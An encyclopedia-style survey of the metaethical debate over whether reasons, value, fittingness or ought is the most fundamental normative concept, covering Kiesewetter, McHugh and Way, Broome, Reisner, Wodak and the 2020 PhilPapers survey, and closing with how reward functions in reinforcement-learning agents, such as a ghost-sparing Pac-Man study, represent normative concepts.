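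An example from Kiesewetter challenges value-first accounts of reasons for action more directly, because it doesn't depend on promotion. Tommy and Annika put equal effort into a weekend of picking apples, and a juice-maker turns the apples into 100 bottles of juice. She can give each of them 50 bottles, or give one of them 60 and the other 40. She seems to have a reason to divide the juice equally. Suppose that each bottle would benefit either of them by the same amount, and that an unequal division wouldn't affect anybody's relationships. Then the equal division produces no more total benefit than the unequal one.

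A value-first philosopher could say that equality is good in itself. But then, if the juice-maker had to choose between dividing the bottles 60 to 40 and smashing them all, she would have some reason to smash them, though a weaker one than her reason not to. Kiesewetter thinks she would have no such reason. The value-first philosopher could more plausibly say that equal division is good because it is just. Kiesewetter replies, as he did about Aaron's bicycle, that the division is just because Tommy and Annika each have a claim to an equal share, and that this claim already includes the juice-maker's reason to respect it.

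The best reply may come from Harry Frankfurt, who thinks that what matters here is respect. Respect involves treating people differently only when they differ in a relevant way. If it is good to treat people with respect, this could explain the juice-maker's reason without assuming that equality is valuable, and it wouldn't give her any reason to smash the bottles. But as Kiesewetter warns, this explanation works only if the unequal division would be disrespectful whether or not anyone had a claim to an equal share. Suppose the juice-maker were giving away her own juice to two strangers, and gave one of them ten more bottles on a whim. If this doesn't seem disrespectful, that is probably because neither stranger had a claim to the juice, whereas Tommy and Annika did.

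## Views that put fittingness, ought or nothing first

It is hard to exclude the demon's threat on a reasons-first account, or to explain on a value-first account why the juice-maker should divide the bottles equally. Some philosophers conclude that some other concept comes first, while others doubt that any does.

### Good reasoning from fitting responses

McHugh and Way, in *Fittingness First*, argued in 2016 that anyone who explains value by fitting attitudes should treat fittingness as basic and not explain it by reasons. Their later book, *Getting Things Right*, develops the view. Its main definitions are roughly these:

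- For something to be good is for it to be fitting to value it.
- For a fact to be a reason for a response is for it to be a premise of good reasoning from fitting responses to that response.
- Reasoning is good if it follows a pattern that, other things being equal, leads from fitting responses to fitting responses.

A belief is fitting if it is true, and an intention is fitting if what you intend is worth choosing.

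Suppose you have a migraine and only a particular tablet will relieve it. On the first definition, relief is good because it is fitting to want it. It is also fitting to intend to get it. If you correctly believe that only the tablet will bring relief, you can reason from that belief and your intention to get relief to an intention to take the tablet. This reasoning is good because when it is fitting to intend an end, it is normally fitting to intend the steps that the end requires. So on the second definition, the fact that only the tablet will bring relief is a reason to take it, or at least to intend to. The goodness of relief and this reason both depend on which responses are fitting, and neither explains the other.

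Bernie's petrol looks like gin, and he can reason just as well from "this is gin" to an intention to take a sip. But his belief is false and therefore unfitting, so he has no objective reason to take a sip.

The demon's threat isn't a reason to admire him either. It is fitting to believe that he will torture you unless you admire him, since this is true, but reasoning from that belief to admiration would take you from a fitting response to an unfitting one. Parfit and Gibbard also denied that the threat is a reason. McHugh and Way think that philosophers who treat reasons as basic can't explain why it isn't. If all we can say about a reason is that it counts in favour of a response, the threat seems to qualify. We could add that you must be able to respond *for* that reason, but this is a strong condition, and nothing in the idea of counting in favour explains it. The condition is much less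 surprising if reasons are premises of reasoning. That would also explain why nobody has a reason for a headache, since you can't reason your way to one.

However, some reasons don't seem to be possible premises. Logins (2022), in *The Explanation View*, considers a building that is on fire without your knowledge. The fact that there is a fire you don't know about seems to be a reason to check the building, but you can't sensibly reason from it, because you would have to believe both that there is a fire and that you don't know there is one. The case of the man who loves surprise parties raises the same problem.

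McHugh and Way explain the weight of reasons by how one piece of reasoning can defeat another. From "I promised to meet my friend" alone, you can reason well to an intention to walk on to dinner. If you add that a child is drowning and that you can't do both, you can still reason well to an intention to wade in, but no longer to an intention to walk on. On their view, this defeat is what makes the danger the weightier reason. Roughly, you ought to wade in because that is the only conclusion you can reach by good reasoning from all the relevant facts. This would be an advantage over buck-passing, which apparently has to treat weight as basic. But perhaps the reasoning towards dinner fails *because* the danger is the weightier reason, in which case weight explains which reasoning is good.

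The fitting-attitude account of value also helps with a doubt about goodness. Peter Geach and Judith Thomson could make sense of something's being good to eat, or good for Alfred, but not of its being just plain good. If they were right, a value-first philosopher who starts from plain goodness would be starting from an idea that makes no sense. But people clearly value happiness for its own sake, and we can ask whether it is fitting to do so.

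### Getting things right

McHugh and Way say that a fitting attitude gets things right, but they deny that this just means representing things accurately. Kauppinen (2024), reviewing their book in *Mind*, thinks this leaves them with a jumble of relations. Some people merit admiration, but truths don't merit belief, and it is more natural to call a true belief accurate. A fitting intention is neither accurate nor merited by the action. Perhaps some of these relations consist in having reasons and others in accuracy, which needn't be normative at all. If so, there is no single relation of fittingness to put first.

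A fittingness-first philosopher can reply that reasons vary just as much. The way evidence favours a belief is very different from the way the prospect of relief favours taking a tablet, yet few people conclude that "reason" is ambiguous.

Kauppinen also suggests that we could explain good reasoning in terms of reasons. Reasoning is good, he proposes, if its premises would together give you sufficient reason for the conclusion if your beliefs were true and you had sufficient reason for your intentions. Bernie's reasoning is good because he would have sufficient reason to take a sip if the glass did contain gin and he had sufficient reason to drink gin. Having made a promise isn't always sufficient reason to keep it, so Kauppinen allows that the premises need only make a better case for the conclusion than for the obvious alternatives. In ordinary cases this seems to work about as well as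 McHugh and Way's account. But it doesn't explain why the demon's threat isn't a reason, because it takes for granted which facts are reasons.

*Fittingness and Good Reasoning* raises another objection, that some transitions preserve fittingness without being good reasoning. For example, leaping from "it is raining" to a difficult theorem of arithmetic can never take you from a truth to a falsehood, because the theorem is always true, but it is still a terrible way to reason. McHugh and Way require that good patterns be ones a thinker can competently follow. This may exclude the leap, but then their account explains good reasoning partly in terms of competence.

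Reisner's *Against the 'First' Views* (2023) raises a dilemma about whether fittingness guides us. If it doesn't, being a reason involves something more than fittingness, since reasons do guide us, at least in a weak sense. If it does, fittingness looks like one kind of reason, the kind that comes from the relation between an attitude and its object. Reisner doesn't claim that this is conclusive, and McHugh and Way have a fairly good answer. They can say that facts guide us when we reason from them, and that fittingness is still what makes the reasoning good.

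Fittingness might also seem too thin to explain serious wrongs. *Fittingness and normativity* (2014), a blog post by a defender of the view, considers the objection that the same relation can hardly explain both why gratuitous torture is atrocious and what is wrong with believing that grass is purple. It replies that the difference doesn't come from the bare relation of fittingness. This seems right, because torture merits horror and determined opposition, while the belief about grass merits only being given up. Reasons-first philosophers have to say something similar, since on their view you also have a reason not to believe that grass is purple.

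### Reasons as explanations of what you ought to do

Broome starts from *ought*, meaning what you ought to do all things considered. He treats it as a relation between a person and a state of affairs. Suppose Alf and Beth are competing to pick up litter. Perhaps Alf ought to beat Beth and Beth ought at least to match him, although they can't both succeed. So Broome can allow for agent-relative duties like Ann's without agent-relative values.

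Broome then defines two kinds of reason. The first is whatever explains why you ought to do something. For example, you ought to visit Mr Reed because he is the best dentist around. An outweighed reason can't be of this kind, because you ought not to do what it favours. Broome therefore defines the second kind by its role in a weighing explanation, in which some considerations have weight for an act, others have weight against it, and you ought to do it if the first group is heavier. Similarly, physicists can define forces by their role in explaining why a body accelerates.

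We can define reasons by *ought* even if reasons explain what we ought to do. Similarly, we define a magnet as something that makes iron tend to move towards it, even though the magnet explains why the iron moves. The child's danger explains why you ought to wade in, and for the danger to be a *reason* is just for it to have this explanatory role.

This definition also excludes some things that count as reasons on Star's view, which treats reasons as evidence of what you ought to do. As Logins reports, Broome imagines an extremely reliable newspaper that publishes an article saying a minister ought to resign. The article is excellent evidence that she ought to, but it isn't a reason for her to resign, because it doesn't explain why she ought to.

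Broome argues against the primacy of reasons, but first clarifies what a reasons-first philosopher should treat as basic. Many reasons are ordinary natural facts, such as the fact that apple pips contain cyanide, and these aren't basic elements of normativity. She should instead treat as basic the relation that holds when *there is reason*, to some degree, for a person to do something. She then has to explain *ought* in terms of this relation. She can't say that you ought to do what you have conclusive reason to do, because "conclusive reason" means reason strong enough to make it the case that you ought to do it. She can avoid this circularity by saying that you ought to do whatever you have *most* reason to do.

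Broome has three objections to this proposal:

- We ordinarily think that you ought to do something *because* you have most reason to do it. If having most reason is the same thing as its being the case that you ought, it can't also explain it.
- Some oughts may not depend on weighing at all. Suppose there is an absolute rule against contradictory beliefs, which holds however much good such beliefs would do. If you have most reason to obey it, that is because you ought to, and not the reverse.
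- Starting from *ought* is more economical, because a reasons-first philosopher still needs the concept of *ought*, whereas an ought-first philosopher can do without a separate relation of there being reason.

The first objection works only against philosophers who say that the two are identical. A reasons-first philosopher who states her view in terms of grounding already agrees with ordinary thought that you ought to do something because of your reasons. The second objection is better, but it depends on there being absolute rules. She could reply that a contradiction gives you a reason that nothing can outweigh. Broome finds it strange to treat the rule as something to be weighed while guaranteeing that it always outweighs everything else, though he admits that we could extend our concepts to allow this.

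Logins sets out several objections to Broome's own account, many of which come from John Brunero. A full explanation of why you ought to save a drowning toddler would include the fact that you wouldn't be risking a hundred other lives. But that fact isn't a reason to save her; the reason is that she is drowning. Outweighed reasons raise another problem. Suppose you ought not to travel to the seaside because you have a broken leg. It would sound like a joke to explain this by saying that the weather there is lovely and a friend has offered you a free house. Yet these facts are part of the weighing explanation of why you ought to stay at home.

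Stephen Kearns and Star raise the more basic worry that we can't understand a weighing explanation unless we already know what it is for something to count in favour of an act. Broome says that the considerations in favour of what you ought to do are the ones on the winning side. But it is unclear how we could tell which side a consideration is on without knowing what it favours.

Perhaps we could test this by changing the case. If you ought to walk on to dinner once the child is safe, but could just as well go home if you hadn't made the promise, then the promise counted in favor of walking on. This test uses only claims about what you ought to do in various situations. It would be less reliable if, as some philosophers think, a fact can count for an act in one situation and against it in another.

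Even if Broome is right, he has settled only part of the dispute between reasons and value, because he deliberately sets aside whether the right or the good comes first. Someone could explain value in terms of reasons, and reasons in terms of *ought*, a view close to Ewing's (1947). Someone else could agree with Moore (1903) that duty depends on value, and use Broome's definition to explain reasons in terms of duties.

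### Value and reasons side by side

Dancy suggested that neither the goodness of Scanlon's resort nor your reason to go there explains the other. Ross is naturally read in a similar way, since he thought neither rightness nor goodness could be defined in terms of the other. In *Getting Attitudes Right*, a critical notice of McHugh and Way's book, Howard (2025) lists Dancy with Parfit and Scanlon among those who put reasons at the centre of ethics. That is compatible with the no-priority view, because reasons can be central to ethics without explaining value.

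The best argument for this view comes from cases that are hard for its rivals. Two of these, the lonely death and the pointless promise about shoelaces, are Dancy's. A buck-passer has to explain away the first, and a value-first philosopher has to explain away the second. Someone who thinks that neither value nor reasons come first can accept both.

Rowland, who now publishes as Cosker-Rowland, objected that this view does not explain why value and reasons usually go together, and that it requires more basic properties than we need. The first objection has some force even if there are exceptions. Nearly everything good gives somebody a reason, and we would expect far more exceptions if value and reasons were independent.

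But value and reasons need not be independent if neither comes first. Wodak points out that many philosophers of mind define mental states by what they do together. For example, beliefs and desires jointly produce action, and we can't say what either does without mentioning the other. On this model it is no coincidence that creatures with beliefs usually have desires, although neither comes first. McHugh and Way mention John McDowell and David Wiggins as defenders of no-priority views. A view on which value and reasons depend on each other would answer Rowland's first objection better than Dancy's suggestion does, but its defenders would have to say what the two do together.

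The second objection is an argument from parsimony. If we can explain value in terms of reasons, we need one basic normative property where Dancy needs two. Rabinowicz calls this kind of simplification "conceptual gain". Reisner replies that being good, being a reason and being fitting seem distinct enough not to call for reduction, so the simplification is worth having only if the reduction is natural. The buck-passing account is also not obviously the simpler theory, since it has gained conditions over a few decades to exclude cases involving demons.

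Wodak adds that being able to do without a concept doesn't show that something else explains it. The logician Alonzo Church described a view called "ontological misogyny", which replaces every fact about women with a fact about men and fatherhood. This might let us state everything we want to state about women, but it wouldn't show that men are more basic than women. Similarly, logicians can define "or" using only "and" and "not", but it doesn't follow that "and" is more basic than "or". Parsimony also doesn't help us choose between the reasons-first and value-first views, since each has one basic normative property.

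### An arm that nobody may favour

Reisner argues that value must be basic because it can change while reasons and fittingness stay the same. In his main example, a powerful being relieves suffering around the world whenever she waves her left arm, as long as nobody ever favours her doing so. If anybody ever does, her waving causes suffering instead. Her waving is good while nobody favours it, but nobody has a reason to favour it, because doing so would be bad. So something can be good even if there is no reason to favour it. Unlike Bykvist's egrets, this being could live in a world full of people.

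The argument assumes that you have a reason to favour something only if you could favour it while still having that reason. Reisner thinks fittingness has a similar limit. It would be very odd to say that gratitude to Sophia is fitting, but not if you are grateful to her.

A buck-passer can accept this assumption and still answer the example. The waving is good because it relieves suffering, and everyone has a reason to favour that relief. She can explain the value of a means by the value of what it leads to, so she doesn't need a reason to favour the waving itself. Reisner admits that his example works most clearly for instrumental value, so he offers another. Suppose that unconditional love is good in itself, and that a god has decided that Xenophon will never love a certain person unconditionally if anyone favours his doing so. Then nobody can favour this instance of love, however good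 it is. As with Hurtig's unnoticed truth, the buck-passer would probably have to say that the instance is good because it is a case of unconditional love, which we *can* favour.

Reisner takes these examples to refute every simple view on which one normative property comes first, but they are much less of a problem for value-first views. If there can be value without reasons, reasons can't explain all value, though value could still explain all reasons. Raz expected there to be value without reasons where nobody can respond to it. Among value-first views, the examples refute only those on which everything good must give somebody a reason to favour it.

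In a doctoral thesis on fittingness, Ó Maonaile (2025) similarly argues that neither value nor the balance of reasons can explain fittingness, and that no single category explains all the others.

### Whether anything has to come first

Wodak thinks the whole debate rests on an assumption nobody has defended, that one normative thing explains all the others. Philosophers of mind don't assume that one mental state explains the rest and then argue about whether it is belief or desire. Thales is said to have held that everything is water, but physicists no longer assume that one physical thing explains all the others. Wodak asks why we should expect this of the normative if we don't expect it of the mental or the physical.

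McHugh and Way say explicitly that they don't assume a single normative property is basic. They treat this as a hypothesis, which is attractive because normative properties are so closely connected and a single basic property might explain the connections. But Cosker Rowland (2017), in *Reasons or fittingness first*, describes their main argument as one for accepting fittingness-first *rather than* reasons-first. Wodak objects that arguments of this form show only which view is best if some view of this kind is true. This seems fair, though a hypothesis can also gain support from what it explains. If the definitions in *Getting Things Right* did explain value, weight and duty, that would support more than a conditional conclusion.

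Wodak's alternative is that specific normative features explain general ones, as happens with colour. A scarlet letter is red because it is scarlet, and coloured because it is red. Similarly, an act might be wrong because it is unjust, and have a normative property because it is wrong. This differs from explaining what a square is, where we start with a general feature, being a rectangle, and add equal sides. Normative explanations would then end in many specific features, such as justice, kindness and courage, rather than in one general feature. Schroeder has objected that if reasons had no common nature, they would be like pieces of jade, which can be either of two different minerals. Wodak replies that colours have no common ingredient either, but they resemble each other enough to form a family.

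He admits that the comparison has problems. Whatever is scarlet must be red, but an act that keeps a promise need not be one you ought to do, because a stronger reason may outweigh the promise. And a ball can't be both red and blue all over, but a graceful rescue can be both morally and aesthetically good. He suggests that we might keep only the idea that normative properties resemble each other.

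This gives us a reason to stop asking which concept explains all the others, but we can still ask whether value explains reasons, since Wodak says that one normative property can come before another without coming before them all. The colour model doesn't settle this narrower question, because we still need to know what injustice and courage are. Scanlon explained courage as a tendency to respond correctly to reasons, while Heuer thought that specific values like cruelty explain why there are reasons. Both could accept Wodak's order of explanation, from the specific to the general, and still disagree.

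Despite its title, *Everything First* (Lord 2023) defends a version of the reasons-first view. Lord analyses reasons in terms of fittingness, *ought* and value together. This would ordinarily refute the view, since it makes reasons depend on three other normative notions. But Lord argues that fittingness, and the kinds of *ought* and value he uses, aren't robustly normative. They may be like the standard set by a recipe for *cacio e pepe*, which needn't give you any real reason to follow it. If all three are of this sort, reasons can still be the first thing with real authority, just as they are on Schroeder's view, where they rest on desires.

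McHugh, in *Attitudes and the Normativity of Fittingness*, from the same symposium, treats fittingness as normative in its own right. The two could therefore agree that reasons depend on fittingness and still disagree about whether reasons come first. Which view is right depends on whether someone who admires a cruel demon has made a mistake that matters in itself, or has only broken the rules of admiration, as a cook might depart from a recipe.

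## Why philosophers divide

According to Schroeder, critics of the reasons-first view call it the orthodoxy, although only a few philosophers have endorsed it wholeheartedly. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, lists a Bielefeld project called REASONS F1RST. Its organisers find the approach highly attractive but say that it still lacks systematic exploration. Yet in a late 2020 survey by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, more philosophers chose value than reasons.

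### How philosophers answered in 2020

The organisers of the PhilPapers survey asked whether fit, *ought*, reasons or value is the most fundamental normative concept. According to *Survey Results*, 861 people answered, and another 252 skipped the question or said they weren't familiar enough with it. Of those who answered, 37 per cent accepted or leaned towards value, 25 per cent reasons, 14 per cent *ought* and 7 per cent fit. Some endorsed more than one answer, and about 30 per cent didn't endorse exactly one.

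Value's lead may be smaller than it looks. Of the 1,785 philosophers who completed the survey, only about 300, chosen at random, had to respond to this question. The others saw it only if they volunteered for extra questions, and people who volunteer for extra questions may not be typical. So the organisers also reported the random group separately, and then adjusted its answers to match the gender and specialisms of everyone they had invited. These percentages are lower because they include people who skipped the question:

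| | Everyone who saw the question | Random group | Random group, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 28.9% | 29.8% | 29.8% |
| Reasons | 19.7% | 24.8% | 27.7% |
| Ought | 11.0% | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| Fit | 5.7% | 4.3% | 4.8% |

In a group of about 300, a gap of two or even five points could easily be due to chance. Fewer than a quarter of the invited philosophers completed the survey, and adjusting for gender and specialism can't correct for every way they differ from those who didn't.

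The organisers list only one difference between specialists and other philosophers on this question, and it concerns fit. Among people who chose at least one of the four concepts, 17.5 per cent of specialists in metaethics (the study of what normative facts and judgements are) chose fit, compared with 8.1 per cent of everyone else.

The answers are also hard to interpret, because the question didn't define "fundamental". A philosopher who thinks that duties depend on value, but has never considered what value depends on, might well have chosen value.

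### Moral theory

An obvious guess is that consequentialists put value first and their opponents put reasons first. But we can find a well-known philosopher for every combination:

| | Consequentialist | Not a consequentialist |
|---|---|---|
| Value-first | Moore, in 1903 | Raz, about reasons for action |
| Reasons-first | Portmore | Scanlon |

Moore and Scanlon fit the guess. *The Buck-Passing Account of Value: Lessons from Crisp* (Liao 2009) quotes Moore's decision in *Principia Ethica* to use "right" only for what is good as a means. Moore counts as value-first only in that book, since he later gave up defining duty by goodness. Scanlon explains value by reasons, partly to avoid the idea that we must promote as much value as we can.

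Portmore is a consequentialist because he thinks what you may do depends on how the available outcomes rank relative to you. But on Maguire's reading, Portmore explains this ranking in terms of reasons for desires. Raz explained reasons for action in terms of value, while denying that we must always promote it. His classification as value-first is the least certain, because he didn't explain reasons for belief in terms of value.

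All four combinations are possible because consequentialism says that the value of outcomes makes acts right, but does not say what makes an outcome valuable. A consequentialist can add that an outcome is valuable because there is reason to want it. The traditional vocabulary makes this hard to see. Liao, for example, writes of the priority of "reasons or the right" over "value or the good", as if these were a single question. Portmore is a consequentialist who puts reasons to want things, not the rightness of acts, before value. In Liao's terms he would be putting the right before the good, which sounds like a contradiction for a consequentialist.

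The survey's organisers also published a list of the strongest correlations between answers, going down to 0.35, where 0 would mean no correlation and 1 a perfect one. Consequentialism has a correlation of 0.42 with saying that you ought to push a man off a footbridge to save five others, but no pair on the list includes an answer about normative concepts. So the connection between consequentialism and choosing value is probably not very close, though consequentialists may still choose value more often than other people do. That would make sense, since a value-first philosopher who rejects consequentialism has to explain why some values call for something other than promotion.

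### What can be reduced

Philosophers also bring views about what normative facts ultimately are. Schroeder has argued from one such view to the conclusion that reasons come first. His argument is roughly this:

1. There are normative facts, and we can analyse them in non-normative terms.
2. Very probably, we can analyse at most one normative property or relation in such terms directly.
3. The relation of being a reason is the likeliest candidate.
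4. So we can probably analyse all other normative properties in terms of reasons.
5. If the things we use to analyse a property are more fundamental than the property, reasons probably come first.

The second step has to be about *direct* analysis, because on this view every other normative property has an indirect analysis in terms of reasons. One could defend the step by arguing that if being good and being a reason had separate analyses with nothing in common, it would be unclear why both are normative.

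Schroeder can support the third step with his own analysis, which uses only desire, promotion and explanation, none of which seems to be normative. On this analysis, the dancing at tonight's party is a reason for Ronnie to go because it helps to explain why going would promote something he desires. It is harder to find a natural property that friendship, knowledge and a warm bath share and that could make them good.

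A hedonist who thinks that being good is just being pleasant can accept Schroeder's first two steps, replace reasons with value in the third, and conclude that value comes first. So the argument favours reasons only if his analysis of reasons is more plausible than her analysis of value. Each analysis has an obvious difficulty, since the hedonist has to say that friendship and knowledge are good only because of the pleasure they bring, and Schroeder has to explain why someone who doesn't care about a drowning child still has a reason to save her.

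Many philosophers reject the first step, and Schroeder admits that not all of them can accept the argument. On a separate question about morality, 32 per cent of respondents accepted or leaned towards naturalist realism, the answer closest to that step, while 27 per cent chose non-naturalism. Parfit and Moore were both non-naturalists, but Parfit put reasons first and Moore put value first. So the two sides differ no more consistently in metaethics than they do in moral theory.

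One attraction of buck-passing may be the hope of "demystifying value", a phrase Liao takes from Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen. On Scanlon's account, goodness is non-natural only because the question of which properties give reasons is normative. This will appeal to someone puzzled by Moore's idea that good things have a simple extra property. But for someone puzzled by how anything could be irreducibly normative, the account just moves the puzzle from goodness to reasons.

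### Choosing and ranking

Suppose you are deciding whether to spend Sunday with your aunt in hospital or finish work due on Monday. You think of her loneliness and the deadline as considerations for and against going. Ranking the two possible Sundays first would be odd. Now suppose you read that a storm has turned away from an island where 300 people live. You have nothing to decide, and you naturally think that this is much better than if the storm had hit. Saying there is more reason to be glad about it seems roundabout.

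Philosophers who think mainly about the first kind of case tend to start from reasons, and those who think mainly about the second tend to start from value. McPherson and Plunkett point out in *Conceptual Ethics and the Methodology of Normative Inquiry* that philosophers use different concepts to state their central question. Some ask what a person ought to do, all things considered, and others ask what she has most reason to do. Those who ask the second question are already treating the answer as a matter of reasons.

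The two starting points also differ in structure. Schroeder takes outcomes to be propositions about how things turn out, and actions to be properties that agents can have, such as visiting one's aunt. The outcome in which you visit your aunt is the same outcome for you and for a stranger. But if you each visit your own aunt, you do the same thing and bring about different outcomes. So it is puzzling that you should care especially about what *you* do or about *your* relatives if we start by ranking outcomes, but not if we start from a person making a choice.

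None of this shows which view is true, because we often discover a thing before we discover what explains it. A doctor starts with a patient's fever and works back to the infection that causes it. Similarly, we might start deliberating from reasons even if value explains why they are reasons.

A starting point can influence which conclusions people are willing to accept. Someone who starts from choices will see a lonely death that nobody could have mourned as an unusual case, and won't mind a slightly awkward account of why it is bad. To someone who starts from rankings, that death is an ordinary example of something bad, and the unusual case is a binding promise to do something pointless. This would explain why examples that seem decisive to one side often don't persuade the other, and it probably explains more of the division than moral theory or metaethics does. But this is a guess about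 psychology, and the survey had no question that could test it.

### Two ways to pass the buck

The two sides may also mean different things by the same words. Liao's paper is about Roger Crisp's attempt to repair the buck-passing account. Crisp doesn't accept the account, but he thought it would be more plausible if it stopped treating reason-giving properties as natural. He argued that your reason to admire the *Mona Lisa* comes from its beauty, not from the natural properties that someone with no aesthetic sense could also understand. Grace and delicacy also call for very similar responses, so we can't easily distinguish them by the responses they give us reason to have. We can't easily distinguish them by lists of natural properties either, because we would need the concept of grace to see why the properties on one list belong together.

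Crisp therefore suggested that the properties that make things good and give us reasons are always evaluative. Liao replies that this gives up what most people want from the account, which is that reasons come first. If a property gives us reasons because of the value it involves, then value explains reasons.

Liao seems right about Crisp's proposal, but Scanlon conceded only that evaluative properties *often* give reasons. Suppose that a joke's being funny is a reason to tell it. A buck-passer can say that to be funny is to have features, such as a sudden change of meaning in the last line, that are reasons to be amused. This explains the reason to tell the joke by its funniness, and its funniness by reasons that non-evaluative features give. The explanation can't end there if only evaluative features can give you a reason to be amused. Even then, it wouldn't follow that value explains reasons.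 The beauty of a painting could be a reason to admire it without explaining what it is for anything to count in favour of anything else, in which case neither value nor reasons would come first.

Liao also suggests that some people in this debate are really asking how general evaluative concepts, such as *good*, relate to specific ones, such as *graceful* or *courageous*. Wallace said any question of priority here seemed to be about the general and the specific, and Scanlon accepted Wallace's interpretation of his view. On this interpretation, goodness passes the buck to properties like pleasantness and beauty, which may themselves be values.

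Philosophers who disagree about whether reasons come from value can easily talk past each other, and both sides could be right. One philosopher says that reasons don't come from value, meaning that a resort's goodness adds nothing to the reason its pleasantness gives you to go. Another says that they do, meaning that pleasantness is a value and is why you have a reason to go.

In *Beyond Normativity*, Finlay (2024) thinks the problem is much wider. He compares recent work on normativity to the wheel of rebirth in Indian religions, because philosophers keep making the same moves about "ought", "value", "reasons" and "fit" in turn. He blames a four-way ambiguity that runs through all normative language. If he is right, we can't escape the problem by switching from one of these words to another. In *Defining Normativity*, however, he considers Parfit's claim that philosophers use the word "normative"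 with different meanings, and finds some grounds for optimism that they have a common subject.

### If the terms were fixed

We can test how much of the dispute is verbal by imagining that both sides stop using "value" and "reason" without qualification. They say "worth wanting for its own sake" or "beautiful" instead of "valuable", and they specify whether a reason is a reason to do something or to want something. They also distinguish facts that explain what we ought to do from considerations that would move a rational person, as Wedgwood recommends.

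Some disagreements would then disappear. We could list what Raz thought explains what, and nobody would need to argue about which side he is on. The same is true of someone who explains reasons for action by what is worth wanting, and what is worth wanting by reasons to want it. Her colleagues may call her value-first if they are interested only in action, or reasons-first if they are interested in everything normative, but they can agree about what her view is.

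Fixing the terms wouldn't settle whether all value is to be promoted or whether normative facts reduce to natural ones, though the positions surveyed above suggest that answers to these questions needn't determine which concept comes first. It also wouldn't settle whether every reason to do something depends on something's being worth wanting. Kiesewetter denies that Bruno's reason not to take Aaron's bicycle depends on this, and someone who disagrees with him may have to say that Bruno is free to take it whenever no harm would result.

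That leaves the question whether friendship is worth wanting because there is reason to want it, or there is reason to want it because it is worth wanting. So far, the two answers have led to different difficulties. Cases involving demons and unmourned deaths are difficult for reasons-first accounts, and cases involving pointless promises are difficult for value-first accounts, so there is clearly something to disagree about. But suppose each side improved its account until they agreed about every case, real or imaginary. They would then disagree only about which of these facts holds because of the other. Philosophers who accept that some normative facts ground others can still think that only one side is right, while those who are sceptical about grounding will think that there is nothing left to disagree about.

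## Representing value in artificial agents with reward functions

Someone who builds an artificial agent has to represent what is good, or what the agent ought to do, in a form that a computer can use, even though philosophers haven't agreed about which normative facts explain which. One common form is a number called a reward. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) ask which normative concepts apply to agents that learn from rewards.

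### States, actions and rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns what to do by trial and error. The designer describes the agent's surroundings as a set of *states*. In each state the agent can take one of several *actions*, which leads to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. Each step also earns a *reward*, a positive or negative number set by a *reward function*. A *policy* specifies what to do in every state. The agent tries to find an optimal policy, one with the highest expected total reward. Later rewards usually count a little less than earlier ones.

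In the video game Pac-Man, the player eats dots in a maze while being chased by ghosts. *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf et al., 2018) uses a version with a reward of 10 for each dot, 500 for eating them all, −500 for colliding with a ghost and −1 for every step. Two capsules in the maze let Pac-Man eat ghosts for a short time, and each ghost is worth 200. Each step down an empty corridor has a reward of −1, but it can still be part of an optimal policy if there is a capsule at the end.

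Knoks and Slavkovik first treat the reward as the agent's self-interest, and then suppose that a separate reward function represents morality. In both cases they apply normative concepts in the same way:

- An action in a state is good, considered by itself, if its reward is positive, and bad if its reward is negative.
- The action is right, and choosing it is fitting, if it is part of an optimal policy. So walking down the corridor can be bad by itself and still be right.
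- Policies can also be good, right or fitting.
- A reward comes in degrees, so it can't be a duty or a relation of fittingness. It could be an amount of goodness, or a reason for or against the action.

The distinction between reward and optimal policy fits one of Berker's differences between duty and value, since an action's reward doesn't depend on what else the agent could do, but whether an optimal policy includes the action does. The argument against fittingness is weaker, because Berker thinks fittingness probably comes in degrees too.

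"Right" here means only right by the standard that the reward function sets. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss a toy problem from a 2016 paper by David Abel and colleagues, in which an agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake a cake for three people or to kill them. It earns 1 for baking if baking is ethical and 3 for killing if killing is ethical. The best policy is to ask somebody first and then do whichever is ethical. On the mapping above, killing the three people is morally right if the answer is "kill". Knoks and Slavkovik call the moral theory in this example very odd. A reward function, like a recipe for *cacio e pepe*, can specify what meets a standard without showing that the standard has any authority.

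### One number for everything

Suppose an agent must choose between saving the drowning child and keeping the dinner promise. Its reward is 100 for saving the child, 5 for keeping the promise and −5 for breaking it. Wading in earns 100 − 5 = 95 and walking on earns 5, so the agent wades in, which is right.

But the agent would also get 95 for saving a child and ruining a coat worth 5, with no promise involved. We can't tell from the number that the agent has let a friend down, so we can't use it to explain why the agent owes the friend a phone call.

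Knoks and Slavkovik think this problem arises on either reading of a reward. If a reward is a reason, each action has only one reason for or against it, although the child's danger favours wading in and the promise counts against it. If a reward is an amount of goodness, an action can be good or bad in only one respect, yet a cigarette can be good because it is pleasant and bad because it harms your health. They also expect reasons to come in different kinds, so that we cannot always add them up like numbers.

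A designer can include in the state a record of whether the agent has broken a promise, and add a reward for phoning the friend afterwards. The agent will then phone, but only because of this reward, which the designer could just as easily have attached to phoning a stranger.

She could also keep a list of the amounts that went into each total. The Pac-Man rewards already have separate parts, for dots, ghosts and time. So the problem is more with giving the agent only the total than with reward functions themselves. Maguire adds up weights too, but he starts with separate basic reasons, which we can still name after doing the sum.

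Knoks and Slavkovik complain that "it maximized the reward" is an uninformative answer when someone asks an agent to justify what it did. A good answer would mention the child's danger to explain why it was right to wade in, or the promise to explain why an apology is due.

### Teaching Pac-Man to spare the ghosts

In a 2018 study, Noothigattu and colleagues tried to teach an agent to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts, as a stand-in for following a social or moral rule. They called the rule a constraint, though it isn't one in the sense that Ann's duty not to kill is.

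The researchers trained a demonstrator with a penalty of 1,000 for eating a ghost, and made it act at random 3 per cent of the time to imitate human error. They applied inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, to 100 demonstrations. The inferred weights were 0.00284 for a dot, 0.05507 for winning, −0.97059 for eating a ghost and −0.23434 for losing. A policy trained on rescaled versions of these weights ate an average of 0.03 ghosts per game and scored 1,268.52, compared with 1,675.86 for a policy trained on the game's own points.

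A third part of the system chose between the two policies at each step. The user set the weight of the learned rewards relative to the game's points, on a scale from 0 to 1. At settings up to 0.215 the agent ate a lot of ghosts, and above 0.22 it ate almost none. At moderate settings it followed the ghost-sparing policy while there was a ghost it could eat, and otherwise played for points.

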